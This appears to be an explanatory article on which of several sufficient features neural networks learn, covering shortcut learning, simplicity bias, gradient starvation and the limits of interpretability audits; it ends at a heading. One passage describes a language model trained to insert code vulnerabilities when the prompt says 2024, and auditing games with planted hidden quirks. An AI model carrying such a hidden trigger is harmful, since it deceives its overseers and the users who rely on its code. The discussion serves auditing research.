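# Which of Several Sufficient Features a Neural Network Learns to Use, and What Audits of It Miss

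## Sufficient features, reliance, and what an audit measures

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. The examples define the right answers but often leave open how the network should reach them, because several properties of the input predict those answers equally well. A trained network usually relies on only some of these properties, and which ones it relies on matters as soon as the inputs change. What happens to the others also matters, because a way of solving the task that has no effect now may have one later.

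The smallest example has two shapes and two colours. Every triangle in the training data is red, every square is blue, and the network must answer "triangle" or "square". A rule based on shape gets every training image right, and so does a rule based on colour. The two rules therefore have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and more images of the same kind will never distinguish them. An image that breaks the pattern will, such as a blue triangle, which the shape rule labels "triangle" and the colour rule labels "square".

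Colour and shape are *features*, or cues, which are properties of the input that a network could use to predict the label. A feature is *sufficient* if it alone allows full accuracy, or a stated level just below it, on the training distribution, the population of inputs from which the training examples come. Both features are sufficient here, so they are redundant. A *shift* is a change in the inputs after training. The shifts of most interest make formerly redundant cues predict different labels.

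The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, represents such data as a grid, with shapes along one side, colours along the other, and training images only on the diagonal. To find out which cue a network learned, one tests it on images in which colour and shape vary independently, computing its accuracy once with colour labels and once with shape labels. Accuracy should be high for the cue the network uses and near chance for the other. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that no method can reliably pick the right cue from the diagonal images without further information about which cue will matter later, and that conference papers claiming otherwise usually rest on a hidden assumption.

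Real networks often end up with the rule nobody wanted. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape would have solved the task, and so would location, or even a count of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network learned location. It did well on new images made the same way and fell to guessing once the objects moved. (A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have taken that route.)

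They call this shortcut learning, in which a network adopts a rule that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and relied on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. The word "shortcut", however, implies a judgement about which feature the network should use. People expect a classifier of stars and moons to use shape, but nothing in the training images marks shape as the right feature.

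### Predictivity, availability and reliance

*Predictivity* is how often a feature agrees with the label. In the triangle example it is 100% for both colour and shape, so it cannot explain a preference for either. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish predictivity from *availability*, which is how easily a network extracts and uses a feature. They generated artificial data from two hidden numbers. The sign of each number matched the label with a chosen probability, and they made one number more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. When both numbers had a predictivity of 90%, networks preferred the more available one. When its contribution was scaled up enough, networks preferred it even if it was less predictive.

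*Reliance* is how far the output changes when one feature varies independently of the others. Hermann and colleagues compute a comparative version from test inputs that cover the combinations of the two features evenly:

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ·s| − |Σ ŷ·c| )

The sums run over n inputs, ŷ is the network's yes-or-no answer, and s and c are the signs of the two features. In the triangle example, ŷ is 1 for the answer "triangle" and 0 for "square", s is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and c is +1 for a triangle and −1 for a square. With one input of each kind, a colour rule answers 1 to the red triangle and the red square, so the first sum is 2, the second is 0, and the score is +1. A shape rule scores −1. If the inputs are only red triangles and blue squares, the two sums are equal and either rule scores 0. Reliance is a property of the trained network, but measuring it requires inputs from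 outside the training distribution.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) identified underspecification as a key reason machine-learning models often behave unexpectedly badly once deployed. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that the developers kept back for testing. Developers tend to treat such predictors as interchangeable. In one experiment, fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed scored 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a spread of about 0.1 points. Their scores on corrupted versions of the images varied far more.

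Underspecification differs from a failure in which the shortcut is the best rule for the training data. In that case, every good predictor fails after the shift, and the remedy is different data or a different objective. Under underspecification, some of the equally good predictors would still work after the shift, but the standard test doesn't show which ones. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculated that even modest underspecification makes claims based on a one-point difference between two medical-imaging methods highly likely to be false, however large the test set.

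Underspecification is a property of a training pipeline and the range of networks it might produce. Each trained network is fully specified, because its weights determine its answer to a blue triangle even if it was never given one. If a network answers by colour, it is still an open question what happened to the information about shape.

### Unlearned, unread, masked

A network can come to rely on another feature over shape in three ways. The literature has no standard names for them, and the division below is a provisional one, made to compare the cases that follow.

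Shape is *unlearned* if the network never learned to compute it. This is the natural first guess, because networks trained on some synthetic tasks use only the simplest feature. In a similar effect that psychologists call blocking, an animal that has linked a flash of light to food sometimes fails to link a new, equally predictive cue to the same food. An unlearned feature affects behaviour only after further training on data where colour no longer determines the answer.

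Shape is *unread* if the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to answer) distinguish triangles from squares of the same colour, but the steps that produce the answer don't use that difference. Someone can then make the network use shape by refitting only its last layer.

Shape is *masked* if the network contains a working mechanism that computes shape and could determine the answer, but whose effect is hidden while the colour mechanism is working. If colour is removed from the input, shape may then decide the answer without any change to the weights. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, suspect something similar in small networks trained to classify strings of brackets, where a rule left over from early training has no detectable effect on ordinary inputs but determines the answers on unfamiliar ones.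 This is the worrying state for anyone responsible for a deployed system, because the hidden mechanism can take over without anyone retraining or modifying the network.

In the triangle example, two experiments would largely distinguish the states. The first is to test the network on grey triangles and grey squares. If it classifies them correctly, shape was masked. If its accuracy is at chance, the second experiment is to refit the last layer on a modest number of images in which colour and shape vary independently. If the refitted network can classify by shape, this suggests that shape was unread; otherwise, it suggests that shape was unlearned.

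These categories are less distinct than their names suggest. The pixels determine the shape, so even an untrained network preserves some information about it, which a powerful enough decoder may recover. "Unlearned" can therefore only mean that training did not build a usable computation of shape. Failure on grey triangles also does not prove that a network has no shape mechanism, because grey is an unusual input for a network trained on red and blue.

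### Probes, ablations, patches and circuits

Much of the evidence about losing features comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Here "feature" always means a property of the input, but in that field it often means a structure in the activations, which is how Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

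A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property, such as shape. It tests whether the property can be read off the activations, not whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. A poor score doesn't show that the property is absent, since the probe may be too weak to detect it. But a more complex probe may infer properties that the network itself never uses, as Belinkov (2021) discusses in *Probing Classifiers*. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones.

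*Ablation* tests whether the output depends on an internal component by removing or neutralising it, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average over a dataset. A variant called amnesic probing removes only the information that a probe found. If w is the direction in which the probe reads shape from an activation vector h, the experimenter replaces h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which has no component along w, and checks whether the output changes. A large change is evidence that the network was using the information, but no change proves little, because another copy of the information or another pathway may have preserved the answer. Some language models, for example, have backup heads, components that take over when the usual ones fail.

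*Activation patching* replaces an internal activation with its value from another input to find which components carry the difference between the two inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence with one activation replaced by its saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark.

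The direction of the swap affects what an experiment reveals, especially when components are redundant. Suppose component C gives the right answer if either A or B does. Corrupting A during a normal run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, changes nothing because B still works, so an experimenter who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither A nor B matters. Restoring A during a corrupted run, which they call denoising, brings the right answer back and reveals A's role. Noising shows which activations are necessary to keep a behaviour, and denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it.

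A *circuit* is a set of internal components, with the connections between them, said to carry out a behaviour. Researchers use circuits to answer the broader question of how the network produces an output on the inputs studied. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, they typically test whether the components suffice for the behaviour, without claiming to have found the smallest such set. Barez and colleagues add that it is hard to tell whether an identified computation produces the behaviour alone or jointly with others.

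### What ordinary inputs leave open

An *audit* examines a trained network's internals to support a claim about its behaviour. Audits usually record activations on ordinary inputs, those that resemble the training data. Such inputs cannot separate two perfectly redundant cues. If every triangle is red and every square is blue, a probe trained to detect shape has the same training labels as a probe for colour, so it may succeed by detecting only colour. Patching activations from a red triangle into a blue square swaps both cues together. To separate them, the auditor needs a pair such as a red triangle and a blue triangle, but the blue triangle is a new kind of input.

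Activations on ordinary inputs cannot, even in principle, determine what a network does after a shift. Suppose an internal unit is active only when the input is both blue and a triangle, and no ordinary input is both. The unit outputs zero on every ordinary input, so the strength of its connection to the answer doesn't affect any other activation on those inputs. Probing, zeroing the unit and patching it between ordinary inputs would give the same results whether the connection was strong or absent, but the network's answer to a blue triangle could be completely different.

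A network's internal patterns on ordinary data can still be good evidence of which rule it will follow on new data, since training does not produce arbitrary networks. Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks and used patterns observed only on ordinary data to predict which rule each would follow, with considerable success. But they could check those predictions only by running the networks on the new data.

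Reading the weights avoids this limit, because they determine the network's output for every possible input, but they are hard to interpret. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a pure form of this approach, in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network.

Testing the model on new inputs is more direct, and it works as long as someone thinks of the right ones. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never tried a prompt with 2024 would miss the vulnerabilities.

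Researchers also commonly use planted behaviours like this one to test the audits themselves. In an auditing game, they train a model to hide a quirk and measure how much a tool helps an investigator find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that such quirks come from narrow additional training, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The same doubt applies to a losing feature left behind by ordinary training, because it arises naturally.

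Two questions remain for each case. The first is what determines which sufficient feature a network comes to rely on. Geirhos and colleagues name the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure as influences. The second is what an audit of the mechanism the network relies on can establish about the other sufficient features, and in particular whether it can distinguish features the network never learned from learned features that would determine the output on a different input.

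## Linear and slab features: networks that use only the simplest one

Colour and shape are awkward to use in experiments because nobody can say exactly how much simpler one is than the other. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by building inputs out of separate numbers, usually fifty. Each number is a feature that determines the label on its own, but some features require a more complicated rule than others. When one feature required a simpler rule than all the others, the trained networks used only that feature.

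### Slabs, linear pieces and the randomisation test

A *linear* feature is a number between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold at zero separates the classes. A *slab* feature places the classes in alternating bands. In a 3-slab feature, negative examples are in the middle band and positive examples are on both sides, so a classifier needs two thresholds. A 5-slab feature needs four and a 7-slab feature needs six.

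Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. The number is one for a linear feature and k − 1 for a k-slab feature. They randomly rotate the data, which spreads every feature across all fifty input positions.

The test for reliance divides the features into a set S, usually just the simplest feature, and the rest, Sᶜ. It keeps each test example's label but replaces its value of S with the value from another example drawn at random. S then carries no information about the label, so if performance falls to chance, the network depended on S. The test then does the same with Sᶜ, which leaves half of the altered examples with slab values that all belong to the wrong class. If nothing changes, the network's output does not depend on Sᶜ.

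They report accuracy and AUC, which measures how well the network's scores rank positive examples above negative ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). They also compare the scores before and after the replacement. This is a stricter test, because a network could give the same answers and still become less confident when the slabs contradict the linear feature.

### Why the linear weight grows

Shah and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified case. The label y is +1 or −1. The first coordinate, x₁, equals y. The second is a 3-slab feature: x₂ is 0 for negative examples, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for positive ones. The other d − 2 coordinates are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units:

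f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

Here ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output weights vⱼ stay fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢⱼ, which start as small random numbers of typical size 1/(√(dk) · log² d). After a constant number of gradient steps, with high probability, every hidden unit j satisfies:

- linear coordinate: |w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k
- slab coordinate: |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) · log d))
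- noise coordinates together: O(1/(√k · log d))

O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of". The linear weight ends up roughly √d or more times as large as the slab weight, which stays close to its initial size. The network still classifies new examples almost perfectly.

The first gradient step shows why the network uses only the linear coordinate. This step changes wᵢⱼ in proportion to vⱼ times the average of y·xᵢ, counting only the examples on which unit j is active. For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is 1 on every example, so all examples push the weight in the same direction. For the slab coordinate, y·x₂ is 0 on negative examples and equally often +1 and −1 on positive ones. A newly initialised unit is active about equally often on both sides of the slab, so the +1 and −1 terms nearly cancel.

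The network solves the task using the linear coordinate before any unit could start to respond more strongly to one side. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero on any example where y·f(x) is at least 1. When the linear weights are 2/√k, half of the k units each contribute (1/√k) × (2/√k) to the output on a positive example, for a total of 1. Almost no error is then left to change the slab weights, an effect known as gradient starvation.

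### What the experiments found

The same thing happened in experiments without the proof's restrictions. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on one linear feature and many 5-slabs. Randomising the linear feature lowered the AUC to 0.5, while randomising all the slabs left it at 1.0 and the scores essentially unchanged. A network with 2,000 hidden units gave the same result with one linear feature and 249 slabs. Networks given one 5-slab and many 7-slabs used the 5-slab, so the feature a network uses does not have to be linear.

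When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature and trained on the same number of examples, networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn. When the simplest feature was present, networks still favoured it under three optimisers, four activation functions, dropout, weight penalties and initial weights scaled from a tenth to ten times the usual size.

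Two variations did change the outcome. When every feature was a 5-slab, and so equally simple, the slabs a network relied on depended on its random starting weights. The other variation started with a network that already classified by 7-slabs, replaced one slab it did not use with a linear feature, and continued training. The network came to rely on the linear feature too, but kept some of its reliance on the slabs. When training instead started from an even mixture of that network's weights and random ones, the final network relied only on the linear feature.

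Shah and colleagues also built an image version. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST stacked on a photograph from CIFAR-10, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks all classified by the digit. Their AUC stayed at 1.00 when the photographs were random and fell to 0.50–0.53 when the digits were random instead. The photographs are a nearly sufficient feature, since a network trained on that half alone reached 95.4%. It is reasonable to assume that the digit is the simpler half, but nobody counted linear pieces for these images to confirm it.

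A preference for simple features can lower accuracy even without a distribution shift. Shah and colleagues showed this with a *noisy linear* feature, in which a tenth of the examples fall between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their class, so the best possible accuracy from that feature is 95%. They combined it with 49 seven-slab features, each of which allows 100%. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks, and the best versions scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Randomising the noisy linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had memorised most of the ambiguous training examples one by one, although a rule based on a single slab feature would have classified all of them correctly.

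### How far the result reaches

The proof above depends on a linear feature that separates the classes perfectly. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop this condition. They study two-layer networks that start from very small weights, and describe early training with one function of a hidden unit's direction v:

G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ · ReLU(v·xᵢ)

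G(v) measures how well a unit pointing in direction v already agrees with the labels. Once a unit has settled in a direction, it grows exponentially at the rate |G(v)|, so units at the maximum of |G| soon become much larger than the others. In Shah and colleagues' simplified data, |G| is 1/4 for the linear direction and 1/8 for the slab direction, so the linear feature's lead grows exponentially.

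Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the large units gather in a few directions that depend on the data, not on the number of units. For one family of datasets that no straight line can separate, they also show that the network keeps only those directions if training continues indefinitely. This second result assumes that a four-unit version of the network converges in a particular way, an assumption they checked by simulation.

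A different limitation is that the randomisation test requires someone to name the features in advance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, look instead for a small set of directions in the input, described by a projection P, that determines the output. They take the P part of one input and the remainder of another. If the answer follows the first input, and a new network trained only on the remainder is still accurate, the original network ignored useful features. They prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up in this state, using a single coordinate, whenever the features are independent given the label and exactly one of them is linearly separable. (The proof assumes that training converges.)

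They tested this on photographs by training a small network on the 2,048 outputs of a frozen ResNet-50, a large image network already trained on ImageNet. On a two-class task, one direction out of 2,048 was almost enough to classify the images. The small network's accuracy was 93.1%, and it was still 89.9% when everything outside that direction came from another image. But the other directions still affected the network's raw scores. Replacing them changed the scores by 25% to 39% across four datasets, whereas the scores barely changed in the slab experiments.

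*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the claim that networks choose a simple feature over a more predictive one. It treats learning as data compression, in which the best rule minimizes the combined length of its own description and the corrections needed to recover the training labels. An inaccurate rule needs more corrections as examples are added, so with enough data a complex, accurate rule gives a shorter total. On the paper's partly synthetic benchmark, networks changed features in the order this account predicts. If two features are equally predictive, however, the simpler one gives the shorter total regardless of the amount of data.

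A rough calculation suggests that compression does not fully explain the noisy linear result. That experiment had 40,000 training examples, about 4,000 of them ambiguous, so correcting their labels takes about 4,000 bits. A 7-slab rule consists of a direction in fifty dimensions and six thresholds, which takes fewer than 2,000 bits even at 32 bits per number. An ideal compressor that could describe slabs directly would have switched to the slab rule. Either slabs take many more bits to express in a network's weights, or gradient descent does not find them while the linear feature is present.

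The architecture matters too. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used strings of bits as features. The label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits in each string contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings are less available, and random errors in the labels make a feature less predictive. Paren trained fully connected networks (MLPs) and transformers, the architecture behind large language models. In one test, an 8-bit feature with 85% predictivity competed with a second feature of 6 to 12 bits and 50% to 100% predictivity. Given at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better feature in every case.

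This is the opposite of the noisy linear result, possibly because no single bit of these strings correlates with the label. Training therefore may not strengthen either feature immediately and consistently, as it would a linear feature.

Simple features still interfered with learning in a harder test, which combined five short features of 60% predictivity with one perfect feature. With 8,000 examples, both architectures had difficulty using the perfect feature when it was 10 bits or longer, unless the weak features were only 2 bits long. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the MLPs improved but the transformers often did worse. Overall, transformers tolerated noise better than MLPs but handled long features less well. Architecture may not be the only cause of these differences, since the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings.

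Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, isolated the transformers' preference using a task with random errors in its input bits, on which two rules predict the training labels almost equally well. The rules differ in *sensitivity*, the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped. Transformers learned the less sensitive rule. LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture, learned neither rule and memorised the training data. When Peters and colleagues changed the loss to favour sensitive rules, transformers could learn the more sensitive rule, though only within a narrow range of settings.

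### Training a second network to find the alternatives

Inspecting a network that uses only the digit will not reveal that the photograph would also have worked, which is a fact about the dataset. One way to discover it is to train more networks, forcing each to differ from the earlier ones. Repeating the training without this constraint is not enough, because networks that Shah and colleagues trained independently on noisy linear data all relied on the same noisy feature and made the same mistakes.

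Morwani and colleagues do this in sequence by finding the directions that the first network uses, deleting them from the data and training a second network on what is left. In their theoretical setting, they prove that the two networks use different features. On the two-class photographs, they measured how little the networks' mistakes overlapped, on a scale where 100% means no shared mistakes. Two independently trained networks scored 3.9%, while a first network and the second network trained after the deletion scored 21.2%.

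Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many classifiers together. They compute the gradient of each classifier's top score with respect to its input, which shows the input changes that would affect the score most. For each pair of classifiers, they add the dot product of the two gradients to the loss. This penalizes pairs that respond to the same part of the image, while the usual loss still trains each classifier to answer correctly.

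They tested the method on collages of four small images, each of which alone fully or partly determines a two-class label. The table gives the best accuracy in each group of classifiers when only one of the four images was informative.

| Training | MNIST digits | SVHN house numbers | Fashion-MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block informative in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
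| 32 classifiers, different random seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 classifiers with the diversity penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

Every ordinary classifier used only the digits. With the penalty, the classifiers collectively used all four blocks, and each tended to rely on one.

Such a search can show that alternative features exist, but Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to find every useful one. Training too few classifiers may leave several features combined in one classifier, and training too many may split a single feature among several. Finding an alternative also doesn't show whether the original network computes it, but it does give an auditor a specific feature to look for inside that network.

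### Whether the networks learned the losing features

Most of the evidence suggests that the unused features in the slab and photograph experiments were unlearned, but the randomisation test alone cannot establish this, because an unread feature would give the same result. In Morwani and colleagues' photograph experiment, for example, the frozen ResNet-50 had already computed features that the first small network did not use but a second network could. Those features were unread if one counts the ResNet and the small network as a single system.

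Randomisation can also miss a masked feature. Replacing the linear value with one from another example gives the network a clear but wrong signal, so a slab mechanism that works only when the linear feature is uninformative would stay hidden. A better test sets the linear feature to a neutral value, like the grey triangle in the earlier example. The noisy linear data already contain such a test, because a tenth of the examples have an uninformative linear value. A network that classifies the other 90% correctly and guesses on this tenth scores 95%, almost exactly what the networks achieved. This is good evidence that they had no hidden slab mechanism. The noiseless data contain no such examples.

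Either the network never learns the slab feature, or it learns the feature but its output does not use it. In the proof, training barely moves the slab weights from their random starting values, so it does not build a slab detector. But those weights are not zero, so if the hidden layer is much wider than the input, a decoder with large enough weights could still recover the slab coordinate from the hidden activations.

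Tsoy and Konstantinov found a similar faint trace in a larger network. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes of stacked digits and photographs, then trained a linear probe on its last-layer activations to identify the photographs, using images in which the two halves varied independently. The probe's best accuracy was about 45%, compared with 10% for chance and about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. With a mild penalty on large probe weights, accuracy fell by about eight points between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the probe's weights became about fifty times larger. The network therefore retained some information about the photographs, but at a very small scale compared with the information about the digits.

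Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on the two-part images in successive rounds, removing the highest-ranked directions in the weights to make later networks use the photographs. Probes of the middle layers found substantially less information about the photographs in early rounds than in late ones. This is further evidence that the early networks were not simply computing the photograph features and leaving them unused. If they had been, the probes should have found a much smaller difference.

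## Two-moon data: how one feature starves another of gradient

The proof for the slab data showed that almost no error remained to change the slab weights. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) built a general explanation of feature choice on this effect. Their first example is a two-moon dataset, in which the points of each class form a crescent on a plane and the two crescents interlock.

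A two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned different boundaries on two versions of the data. In one version, no straight line separates the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. In the other, a slight shift opened a narrow gap, so the horizontal coordinate alone was enough to separate the classes, and the network ignored the vertical coordinate. A curved boundary would still have classified every point correctly, and would have stayed further from the points than the boundary the network learned. The boundary did not become curved with longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, the Adam optimiser or a different architecture.

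Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" slightly earlier, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), for competition between common and rare features. Suppose every example of a class contains feature A, only a tenth also contain feature B, and neither feature occurs in the other class. They proved, under assumptions about the starting weights, that if training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on every example of the class, its confidence on an input with only feature B is at most 72%. This limit rises as B becomes more common, reaching 99.99% when every example contains B, at which point the theorem no longer implies any disadvantage for B.

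They also ran a test in which both cues were always present. They brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs, then trained a standard deep network to tell dogs from cats. It correctly classified 100% of new images altered in the same way and 43.2% of unaltered ones. They concluded that the network had not learned features such as whiskers, but the test doesn't establish this. Unaltered photographs still differ in brightness, so a network that had learned whiskers but gave brightness more weight could also have failed.

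### How the remaining error scales every gradient

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f be the network's output before conversion to a probability, called the logit. The network gives the correct label the probability σ(yf), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The cross-entropy loss on one example, and its derivative with respect to a weight w, are:

L = log(1 + e^(−yf))

∂L/∂w = −σ(−yf) · y · ∂f/∂w

The factor σ(−yf) is the probability the network still gives to the wrong label. It starts near 0.5 and approaches zero as the network becomes confident in the correct label. It multiplies the gradient of every weight, whichever feature that weight serves, so once one feature has made the network confident about an example, that example contributes very little to learning any other.

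An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Every input has two features, x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, and either one is sufficient. A linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts with both weights at zero. Each weight's gradient is proportional to its feature times the same remaining error, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. Since x₁ is also three times as large as x₂, it contributes nine times as much to the logit throughout training, and x₂ supplies only a tenth of the total.

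A second layer makes the imbalance far greater. Let each weight be the product of two factors, all starting at 0.01. The gradient of each factor is proportional to its partner, so the factors grow exponentially, and those of the larger feature do so at three times the rate. If τ is the learning rate times the remaining error, summed over the steps so far, then for small steps:

- contribution of the larger feature: 0.0003 × e^(6τ)
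- contribution of the smaller feature: 0.0001 × e^(2τ)

When the larger feature contributes 3, e^(6τ) is 10,000 and e^(2τ) is about 21.5, so the smaller feature contributes about 0.002. The remaining error is about 0.05, a tenth of its starting value. Even if training continues until the larger feature contributes 10, the smaller one reaches only about 0.003. Without the larger feature, the smaller one would not be hard to learn. It would reach a contribution of 3 in a little over three times as many steps as the larger feature needs.

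Most of the gap between the two features in this example opens early, while the error is still close to 0.5, because the larger feature grows faster. Starvation acts later, preventing the smaller feature from growing to a useful size.

If a tester set the larger feature to zero, the model would still answer correctly, because the smaller feature's contribution has the right sign. But the model would give the correct answer a probability of only 50.05%, and a little noise would reduce its accuracy to near chance. For practical purposes the smaller feature is unlearned, though the difference between "unlearned" and "learned very weakly" is a matter of degree.

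### The formal account

Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for a *linearised* network, one so wide that its weights barely move during training. Its outputs on the training examples are then approximately ŷ = Φ₀θ, where θ is the vector of weight changes and Φ₀ contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight at the start of training. These derivatives are called the tangent features.

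The next step is to multiply each row of Φ₀ by its label, using a matrix Y with the labels on its diagonal, and take the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions of different strengths:

YΦ₀ = U S Vᵀ

Row j of Vᵀ is feature j. The number sⱼ on the diagonal of S is its strength, and column j of U gives its weight in each example. The network's response to the features is:

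z = UᵀYŷ = S Vᵀθ

Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the final response to j, that is, if dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0, where the asterisk marks the value at the end of training. The theorem concerns two features with a coupling δ:

U = [ √(1−δ²), −δ ; δ, √(1−δ²) ]

With no coupling, each example would involve a single feature. With coupling, each example also involves some of the other, and if s₁² > s₂², then:

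dz₂*/ds₁² < 0

The proof assumes a linearised network, two classes, two features, weak coupling and a loss with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Pezeshki and colleagues ran their experiments on ordinary networks, where the linear approximation may not hold.

These features also need not match cues such as colour and shape, because one direction in the decomposition can mix several cues. In the invented example above, x₁ and x₂ always change together, so the decomposition merges them into one feature, and the theorem does not apply to the split between them. Linearisation also fixes the tangent features at the start of training, so the theorem cannot distinguish a feature that a network never learned to compute from one that it computes and ignores.

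LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result without linearising the network. The label of each d-bit input depends on whether its first two bits differ (XOR), and the third bit is a shortcut that usually agrees with the label. They trained both layers of a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples.

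Both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a large head start because the third bit correlates with the label on its own and neither of the first two does. Once the network uses the shortcut to answer confidently, the growth of the XOR weights falls exponentially as that confidence rises. Given as many training examples as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, the network approaches 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees.

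This proof requires the share of exceptions, examples in which the shortcut is wrong, to shrink towards zero as the strings get longer. But in simulations with a larger share, the error on the exceptions stayed large and pushed the shortcut weights back down. Several hidden units learned XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. Training data with enough exceptions can therefore leave a network with separate mechanisms for both features, but perfectly redundant cues provide no exceptions.

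In multimodal networks, which combine inputs such as text and images, researchers can measure the gradient that reaches each input. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) reports that the stronger input quickly reduced the shared loss, and the gradient reaching the weaker, visual part then faded. This alone is weak evidence of starvation, because gradients also fade when a network has learned everything useful. Giving the parts a training signal beyond the shared loss kept the gradient from fading.

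(Other recent work uses the term more loosely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies it to common words that dominate a language model's training at the expense of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) applies it to a reinforcement-learning method that gets no signal when a model's answers to a question all fail or all pass, which involves no competition between features.)

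### Spectral decoupling

If confidence in one feature starves the others, a penalty on confidence might help. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits:

L = Σ log(1 + e^(−yf)) + (λ/2) Σ f²

In the linearised analysis, ordinary training links the remaining errors of examples that share features. The new penalty cancels that link, so each example's error changes independently. With the penalty, the network again learned the curved boundary on the shifted two-moon data.

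The table shows the main results on images. The CIFAR-10 test makes small changes to the photographs, chosen to cause errors. In the coloured digits, colour usually matches the label in training and usually contradicts it in the test. CelebA contains celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the unwanted cue is gender.

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
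| CIFAR-10, perturbed images | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| Coloured digits, colour reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

In the digit experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues also tested both networks on images with the digits removed and only the misleading colour left. Both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The ordinary network was almost completely certain of its answers. The network trained with spectral decoupling was less certain, so the digit's shape, which it had also learned to use, could outweigh colour when both were present.

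The researchers tuned the digit experiment behind these gains using the test data, as they did for the rival methods, and they say that access to such data can't be assumed in general. On CelebA, they used a modified penalty and chose its four settings to maximise accuracy on the worst-performing group. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Neither cue in the digit experiment was sufficient. A quarter of the labels were wrong, which limited shape to 75% accuracy, and colour predicted the training labels better than that, so a network that relied on colour was partly using the better predictor.

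### Margins as a rival explanation

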